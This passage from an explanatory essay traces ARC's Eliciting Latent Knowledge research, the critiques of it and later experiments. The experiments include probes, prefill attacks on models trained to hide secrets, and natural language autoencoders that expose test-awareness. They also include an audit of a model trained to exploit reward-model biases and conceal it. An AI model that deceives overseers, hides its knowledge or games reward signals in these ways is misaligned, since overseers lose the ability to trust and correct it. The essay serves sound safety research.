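Soares criticized ELK more directly. His main worry is the *sharp left turn*, his term for a point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK, so Soares presented it through an imaginary conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher. He warned that he was probably getting details of everyone's plans wrong. In the plan he described, developers train a reporter alongside a growing AI. The reporter alerts them as soon as the AI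 starts to consider deception, and they train the behavior away.

Soares sees two problems. After the sharp left turn, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and an AI might likewise improve in ways that its developers can't easily affect by further training. The AI's concepts might also change too quickly for the reporter to keep up. He imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learn to read the visual cortex quite well. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists' tools are of little use.

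If the reporter did keep up, it would also have to be very capable, and somebody would have to keep the reporter honest through the same change. Soares thinks this is at least as hard as building an AI that reliably makes diamonds, because "truth" is a more difficult concept than "diamond". He concludes that ELK mostly avoids the hard problem through its assumptions. He called everyone whose plans he discussed "highly commendable" for trying, but did not single out ELK.

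Christiano replied that ARC often thinks about abilities that don't come directly from gradient descent. He listed four sources: a model might search internally for good ideas, patterns of thought might compete inside it until the most powerful win, it might reason about how to think better, or it might build new algorithms with dangers of their own. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. An internal search, for instance, raises much the same difficulty as gradient descent, except that training has to teach the model to align the search. If a model is aligned when it invents a risky new way of thinking, it will also see the risk as a problem and try to solve it.

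Christiano also thought Soares had misunderstood the reporter, which changes together with the predictor rather than being a separate AI that tries to decode a finished alien mind. ARC usually assumes a good reporter before one small step of training and asks how to find a good one after it. Christiano wanted Soares to show that this approach fails by describing what the AI was computing after the sharp left turn and explaining why a reporter could not follow it.

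A commenter objected that making a vague difficulty concrete may be the hard part. If so, the commenter argued, people who only work on concrete difficulties will never get to it, and their plans will ignore whatever they haven't thought of. Christiano answered that he only wanted examples of particular plans failing because of the difficulty, and that these did not have to be formal. He knew of none for the sharp left turn, because existing plans failed for more basic reasons. He compared the objection to telling a cryptographer not to fix a known way of intercepting messages because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

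Another commenter did give an example, a large language model with fixed parameters, some storage, and a simple program that gives it goals. It writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results, and learns from its notes how to prompt itself better. The system might become much more capable without further gradient descent, and a reporter that its developers had trained for the original model might not keep up.

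Alfour had a similar worry about notes on the internet. Christiano agreed that, in principle, a model with something as simple as pencil and paper could carry out kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model itself. He also accepted that such a system might deliberately and creatively disempower everyone without any representation of that fact inside the model. The model would then have no latent knowledge of the plan, so even a perfect reporter couldn't reveal it.

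This is a better objection to ELK than the general sharp left turn argument, because it describes a mechanism. It suggests that a solution to ELK would leave more of the problem unsolved than the Cakey plan implies. But it doesn't show that ELK is the wrong place to start, since a reporter that couldn't be trusted even about a single model would be no help with a larger system that contained it.

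### How much theory

Christiano wanted theory to come before experiments, not replace them. In 2021 he wanted theory to produce a credible proposal, and expected the practical work after that to need orders of magnitude more investment. Experimenters would have to show, for example, that some aspect of what people want was easy enough for models to learn. They would also have to measure whether an aligned system cost 1% more than an ordinary one or many times more. He expected convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety, so experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures.

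He also wanted applied work to go on alongside theory rather than wait for the proposal. Teams need practice with real systems, and experiments might turn up facts that make alignment easier or change how people think about it. His main reason was that he saw perhaps a 50% chance that "no big theoretical insights are forthcoming and empirical work is all that matters".

By 2026 he had moved further in this direction. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says he is mostly proud of a 2016 essay in which he predicted what powerful AI would look like, but thinks it put too much emphasis on inventing new methods and too little on building scientific understanding. He now believes that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" left for the most promising new methods.

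He did not conclude that researchers should wait and learn from failures, because he "wouldn't bet on" a method's failure suggesting how to fix it. His example is an AI that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a reward. He sees an AI that would try to take over the US government as a smarter system doing the same sort of thing, with no conceptually surprising difference between the two.

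If that is true, it supports thinking about remedies now, because people will learn little from the later failure that they can't learn from the earlier one. But it also weakens the claim that present models can't show the failure. Researchers can use present models to test a proposed remedy, though studying those models may not reveal what the remedy is.

A commenter challenged Christiano's description of existing methods, arguing that most of what people call alignment research is just more reinforcement learning in environments vaguely related to good behavior, and that it isn't adequate even for current systems. Christiano replied that he counted such work among existing methods. Current systems fall short of what people intend, but he didn't expect them to take over, and he thought developers could push the same methods much harder than they had. He called this one of the main arguments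 against working on a project like ARC. He thought it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle be good enough for broadly superhuman AI, but that an AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly.

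## What became of ARC's theoretical programme

In the introduction to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. They saw little reason yet to think they were stuck, and thought that nobody had thoroughly explored some of the simplest approaches.

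This forecast was too optimistic. A later reviewer of the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report still described ELK as an open problem, as far as they knew. ARC had a new plan by November 2022, and the second half of the forecast is vague enough that this could count as progress. But the builder-breaker game had produced neither an unbroken strategy nor an unbeatable counterexample. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the question is still unresolved.

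The closest thing to a proof that the problem is hard came later, from outside ARC. In June 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. This makes the tie between the two reporters a theorem. It leaves open how often training would go wrong in practice, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, which ARC turned to next.

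### The public contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered other people prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 to play the builder. To win, an entrant had to specify a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had already described. A strategy could win even if it didn't work, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded eight of them $70,000 in total. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, all less than half of the maximum on offer, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. These awards totaled $274,000 and went to more than a quarter of the proposals.

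Someone sent ARC two rough proposals, and ARC thought its published counterexamples already covered both. One was to force the AI to use concepts compatible with people's, which might make the AI less competitive.

The awards are hard to interpret as progress on ELK. A winning entry exposed a gap in ARC's list of counterexamples, and ARC planned to publish counterexamples along with its summaries of the proposals, so it evidently expected to find counterexamples to the winners too. The contest seems to have helped more with recruitment. One participant remembered weekend retreats about ELK, and people comparing training strategies over lunch and dinner in January and February 2022. The contest gave many junior researchers their first chance to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work.

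### Asking why the diamond appears

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, posted in November 2022, describes a plan that does without a reporter. Nobody trains a model to answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" Instead, an algorithm works out why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond on camera, then checks whether the same reason applies to each new plan:

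1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation, $\pi$, of why the predictor forecasts this appearance. The explanation has to refer to the predictor's parameters and its inputs. "Engineers trained it to match reality" doesn't count.
3. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a diamond on camera, test whether $\pi$ still accounts for the forecast.
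4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspicious.

$\pi$ has to explain why millions of pixels form the complicated pattern of a diamond, why the views from different cameras agree, and why the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. If the predictor simulates light and atoms, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer holds, and the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything as it was.

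This avoids much of what defeated the builder in 2021. People only have to supply scenes in which everything is normal. They don't need to translate the predictor's concepts into their own, and no part of the system learns to give answers that people would believe. But unusual causes are often harmless, so the alarm may go off when nothing is wrong, for example if the owner takes the diamond out for cleaning and puts it back. One of ARC's researchers later listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

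ARC hoped the same method would catch deceptive alignment. The same parts of a deceptive model might produce accurate answers in training and deliberately false ones in use, but for different reasons, so the false answers might show up as anomalies.

ARC kept working on the theory, but it also suggested experiments for others to run, which the ELK report had done only in passing. In one, researchers plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and a detector has to recognize inputs that use it. Another uses the Game of Life, on a 100-by-100 grid with two sensors. In training, the second sensor always fires exactly 200 steps after the first because a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has traveled from one to the other. The detector has to notice when two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing. These experiments have a definite right answer, so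 it would be easy to tell whether a method worked.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

The plan depended on a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. Mathematical proof would be too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that a large network's parameters make it treat objects as permanent. ARC wanted a *heuristic explanation*, a mathematical account of why a computation behaves as it does. Such an account supports a numerical estimate but can be wrong. If someone notices that it leaves something out, they can add to it, and the estimate changes.

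The paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published in 2022, takes one common form of such reasoning as its starting point. When people know of no connection between two things, they provisionally assume that there is none. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of two cameras wrongly shows a diamond in one hour out of 1,000. Without further information, the best estimate is that both are wrong at once in

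$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of all hours. Then somebody points out that both cameras run the same software, which fails in one hour out of 2,000 and makes both of them wrong. The estimate rises to about one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Neither figure is a proof, and another argument could change the estimate again. ARC was looking for a general procedure, written $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)$, that would take any quantity $X$ and any collection of such arguments $\pi$ and return a sensible estimate.

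ARC's programme also depends on suitable arguments existing. For this, ARC relies on what it calls the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that whenever a computation does something that would be very unlikely by a simple estimate, there is a structural reason for it. Mathematicians often reason this way. They may be confident of a claim about prime numbers long before anyone has a proof, because it would take an unlikely coincidence among the primes to make the claim false.

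By 2024 ARC's research centered on heuristic explanations, and ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. The two main uses of these explanations were to tell normal mechanisms from abnormal ones, as in the plan for the vault, and to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to show up in testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried the second on small language models. Their method did better than sampling inputs at random, but not better than methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC still described its approach as builder-breaker, and used experiments mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas.

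One reader thought the research was useful but saw little evidence that everything else should be built on a theory of independence. The reader compared the idea to Stephen Wolfram's belief that a theory of simple grid programs will one day explain all of physics. Someone at ARC said this was probably the best critique of the agenda they had read, and conceded that ARC had spent too long on very specific formal properties that an estimator should have.

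### A critic from inside

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles he saw, which ARC shared on its blog. He had volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans while he worked there, but kept putting it off because he could not describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. Even after more than a year at ARC, he never felt that he fully understood their thinking. Rohin Shah had also found the builder-breaker game hard to use as an outsider.

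Matolcsi's greatest concern was that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of an election in 2008, but the network contains only the resulting association. ARC would have to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But someone might then accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as a brute fact too, and so could miss deception. Matolcsi saw no good way to separate the facts that are safe to accept from those that aren't.

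He also worried that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that the two have a common cause. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing budget trying to rediscover gravity before it got to anything dangerous.

Explanations that appeal to purpose are another problem. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of stocking them, and such explanations are hard to avoid in a world full of agents. But if the explanation $\pi$ amounts to "a competent AI is making sure that the cameras show a diamond", it fits tampering with the cameras as well as it fits honestly protecting the diamond.

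In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC's position had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now aimed to explain everything about a purely computational system. It would accept only regularities in data from the outside world as brute facts, and would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Christiano did not expect the method to adopt a particular model's consistent good behavior as a brute fact, because that regularity is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer planned to choose which behaviors to explain. It would look for a single explanation about the same size as the network, which should make it possible to answer typical questions about the network. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was by then too far from the work to respond in detail.

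This seems a good answer to the example about Obama. But as Christiano acknowledged, it moves the difficulty to an earlier step. ARC now has to find an explanation of an entire trained network, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

### Beating random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that is much easier to check. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as estimating a network's average output more accurately than running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

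The connection with safety is in estimating the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a detector recognizes catastrophic outputs, and it goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and measuring it by testing random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ of them. Somebody who understood this structure could measure each condition separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

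ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that understanding can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$. For every $\theta$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$ itself, that allows an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ to match the accuracy of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs in about the time those runs would take. The first version of this had a loophole, since $\pi$ could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by adding a second input, $c$, which is chosen at random after $\pi$ is fixed. The estimator must then satisfy

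$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G} - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it works from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network accepts $2^n$ inputs and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but the first 100 inputs tested all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator without an explanation for the pattern would answer $100/2^n$, because it revises its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked. This is sensible if the network might be behaving well only on the inputs that people test. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though it thinks its views on what qualifies are firm enough to guide research.

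The explanation may be as large and as unreadable as the network, and only an algorithm will use it, which makes it very different from a reporter that answers questions in plain language.

ARC admitted that before it set the new goal, it had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough. A researcher who had first interned there in 2022 called the progress in 2025 the fastest they had seen, and attributed most of it to the more specific goal. If that is right, ARC had been getting weaker feedback from stories about possible failures than it would have from a numerical measure.

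In May 2026 ARC published its main result so far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix and then applies a fixed function to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. The parameters were random, as they are before training starts. The paper's algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network on any input. It describes the possible values at each layer by their averages, covariances and some higher-order statistics called *cumulants*, and calculates how each layer changes them.

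For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the researchers proved that the algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers networks whose activation function is a polynomial. They also ran the algorithm on networks with $n = 256$ and the more usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero. It outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

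The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling is nearly useless at those probabilities, because 5,695 runs will almost certainly not produce the event.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimized it for the hardware. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

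### Whether this is still theory

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical. By 2026 that described its questions better than its methods. Wu and colleagues had made two adjustments to their algorithm based on mathematical analysis, and they then ran experiments with both removed. As the theory predicted, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. The ELK report contains no comparable experiment.

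A second public contest shows the change even more clearly, because anyone can calculate who did best without sharing ARC's intuitions. In the 2022 contest, people at ARC decided whether an entry required a new counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites people to improve ARC's estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds. Entrants receive a network's parameters and have to predict its neurons' average activity more accurately than a similar amount of sampling would.

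However, these experiments test mathematics about networks that have not learned anything, so they provide no evidence about latent knowledge. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would extend the result through each step of training, is still to come. Training can make some high-order patterns important, and an algorithm that drops those patterns will then give poor estimates. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes making accurate estimates for trained networks as "remarkably hard". Even the very small networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, had no full interpretation when ARC released them.

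ARC's agenda has moved further from ELK. Mechanistic anomaly detection had been ARC's plan for solving ELK, but four years later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the newest post on its blog in November 2026, describes it as an optional ingredient that is mostly on the back burner. According to the post, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and probably nobody at ARC can spell out how it would work.

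ARC's main plan is now to record the structure that training adds to a network, use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, and then train the network to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch the training because of an argument from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters could be scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. This argument still follows the breaker's way of thinking, and it has changed what ARC intends to build. But ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate. The post describes continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

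### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend most of his next six months on this agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behavior of a model with trillions of parameters. He considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind.

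The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent finds networks that solve mathematics problems, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find why they succeed. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The bet conflicts with the breaker's argument in the ELK report that gradient descent may be more efficient than science, though ARC now wants an algorithm to find the explanation.

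If both bets succeed, developers could work out why a model's answers are accurate in training and predict when they will stop being accurate. They might learn that the model answers truthfully only when it classifies its input as part of training. That would achieve much of what ELK was meant to achieve, though by a very different method.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Counting smaller benefits as well, he guesses that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He still considers this an exceptional opportunity compared with the alternatives.

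He also expects to learn the outcome sooner than he expected in 2021. The bet is now specific enough to fail, so he thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The first real test will probably be extending ARC's estimates to trained networks.

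## What later experiments show about the paper counterexamples

Since 2022, while ARC has worked on its theory, other researchers have experimented with trained language models. Their experiments help show whether real models go wrong in the way ARC's breaker imagined, and whether anyone needed ARC's theory to know what to test.

### A fair test

To test the human simulator counterexample fairly, researchers would train a reporter on cases that people can judge. They would then question it about cases where people judge wrongly but the researchers know the truth, and see whether it acts more like ARC's direct translator or its human simulator.

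The model has to know the truth in the test cases, since even a direct translator can report only what the predictor has worked out. People's mistakes in these cases also have to be predictable from what they see, and should include both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is in the room in all 1,000 test scenes where a glass copy would fool a viewer. It may be simulating the viewer, or it may say "yes" to any scene it doesn't recognize. To find out which, the researchers could add scenes where a thief carries off a glass copy in full view while the real diamond stays hidden in the pedestal. A human simulator would wrongly answer "no" in those scenes.

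The worst-case claim is that a given training method fails on some possible model, and a single real human simulator would confirm this for the method that produced it. Successes can't refute the claim, but they can show that failure is uncommon. Suppose a method works on 30 models chosen at random from a large group. If it failed on more than 10% of the group, the chance of 30 successes would be less than $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the failure rate in that group is probably below 10%. But some of ARC's counterexamples need a model that has discovered physics unknown to people, and the group may not include one.

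### Searching for knowledge without labels

A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed doing without human labels altogether. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it transforms layer by layer. A *probe* is a small formula that computes an answer from these activations without changing the model. Burns and colleagues trained probes by *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which assumes that whatever a model treats as true must obey simple logic:

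1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the word.
3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", with as low a loss as possible.

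The loss for each question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "yes", so the researchers counted whichever assignment scored better.

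They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with a series of wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model seems to have held information about the right answers that its outputs didn't reflect. However, a series of correct answers had much the same effect on the model's behavior, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

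The results suggest that something closely related to truth is easy to find in these models. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single question, and a probe trained on product reviews worked about as well on unrelated tasks. This is some evidence against ARC's fear that translation could be enormously complicated, at least for simple questions. But people know the answers to all these questions. A probe that tracked what people believe would do about as well on them as one that tracked what the model knows, so we can't tell from accuracy whether a probe is a human simulator or a direct translator. Burns and colleagues also did not test models that lie, because they knew of no suitable setup.

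### The most prominent feature

A group mostly at Google DeepMind, which included Rohin Shah, then attacked the assumption that few things besides knowledge obey this logic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of a question satisfies CCS equally well. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be anything, such as having an odd number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ then has a loss of

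$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

In ELK's vault example, let $h$ be "the owner believes that the diamond is in the room". The owner's beliefs are as consistent as the facts, so even without labels, a probe that reports those beliefs has a loss of zero, the same as a probe that reports the facts.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be as simple as the probes CCS uses. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

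Another experiment came closer to the human simulator. The researchers told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews whom everyone agreed with, and added a randomly chosen opinion of hers to each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A version of one model further trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated herself emphatically.

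In a subtler variant, the model had to say what a text was about, and Alice never gave her opinion of that text. The model first saw examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the subject was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

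So the breaker's story is at least partly realistic. Language models contain information about what other people think, and a search for consistent beliefs can find this information instead of the model's own latent knowledge. Burns had suggested a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many different groups and famous people.

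The experiments still don't show that training on labels produces a human simulator. The researchers point out that the Alice probes may detect only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, rather than what Alice believes. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. But people lack correct labels in the cases ELK is about, and the researchers left open whether it would be harder to get such labels or to fix the methods that don't use them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the flaw in CCS to an unstated assumption that, after CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge. CCS works only if that assumption holds.

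Farquhar and colleagues ended by asking for better testbeds. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided one the same month, using models trained to make systematic errors in some contexts but not others. This comes closer to a fair test, because a model that answers a question correctly in one context probably still knows the answer when it gets the question wrong in another. But researchers introduced these errors deliberately, and even a probe that recovered every correct answer would not show what a reporter learns when its honest training labels fit two different rules.

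### Models with something to hide

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another AI acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which relied on the model's activations.

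The most effective techniques did not need the activations. In a *prefill attack*, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues it. Suppose they start the reply with "The user's gender is" (an invented example). A model that refuses to answer the direct question may complete this sentence correctly.

These models show that a network can rely on a fact while denying it, which is the situation ELK assumes. They also pass several of ARC's informal tests for knowledge, since the secret affects what they write. But prefill attacks succeed only if the model can put the secret into words, which makes their success less encouraging for ELK. If somebody starts a human simulator's answer with "The diamond is", the simulator will probably continue with whatever a viewer would say.

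### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. The AI company Anthropic published a more flexible approach in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a pair of models, together called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), to translate activations into ordinary text and back.

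Both models start as copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, $h$, and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

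Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many passages and describe what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these descriptions before the main training, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable text. They measured success as one minus the ratio of the remaining error to the error from always guessing the average activation. This score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the main training.

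No person labels anything in the main training, so labelers' mistakes can't favor a human simulator. But a text can score well without stating what the model knows. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model's earlier layers, so if the text repeats what the model has read, the reconstructor can recompute the activation. In the vault example, a text that listed the robbers' actions and described the footage might let the reconstructor work out that the stone was a copy, even though the text never said so.

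Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this danger in general terms and saw some explanations that quoted the input word for word. The explanations can't quote most of the passages in full, because they are shorter. A second danger is that the two models develop a private code. In some early runs without the preparation, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers tested the finished models for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

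### Checking the explanations

Nobody has a list of everything an activation encodes, so the researchers relied on several indirect checks.

The first tests used facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. The explanations mentioned such facts more often as training went on, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models, rose only from 83% to 86%.

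The researchers also compared the explanations with the text the model had read. Many specific claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general subject or reappeared in the explanations of neighboring words. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

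To find out whether the explanations described something that affected the model's behavior, the researchers edited them. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, an explanation suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In a similar test, the model's instructions said it would earn a reward for giving even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model more likely to give the odd number.

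In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

Other explanations concerned beliefs that nobody could check, in particular whether the model thought somebody was testing it. The researchers counted a conversation if an explanation at any of 50 randomly chosen points in it mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those the model never said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less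 than 1% in ordinary use.

The rate went up when the researchers added an activation pattern associated with being tested, and down when they subtracted it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. So the explanations probably reflect the model's suspicion, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was suspicious 26% of the time. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did.

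### An audit with a known answer

The most relevant experiment for ELK used a model trained to hide behavior that the researchers knew about. An earlier Anthropic team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

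An AI auditor then questioned the model and tried to find the single motive behind its odd habits. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the documents about the study in either case. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the explanations described this as a known bias of reward models.

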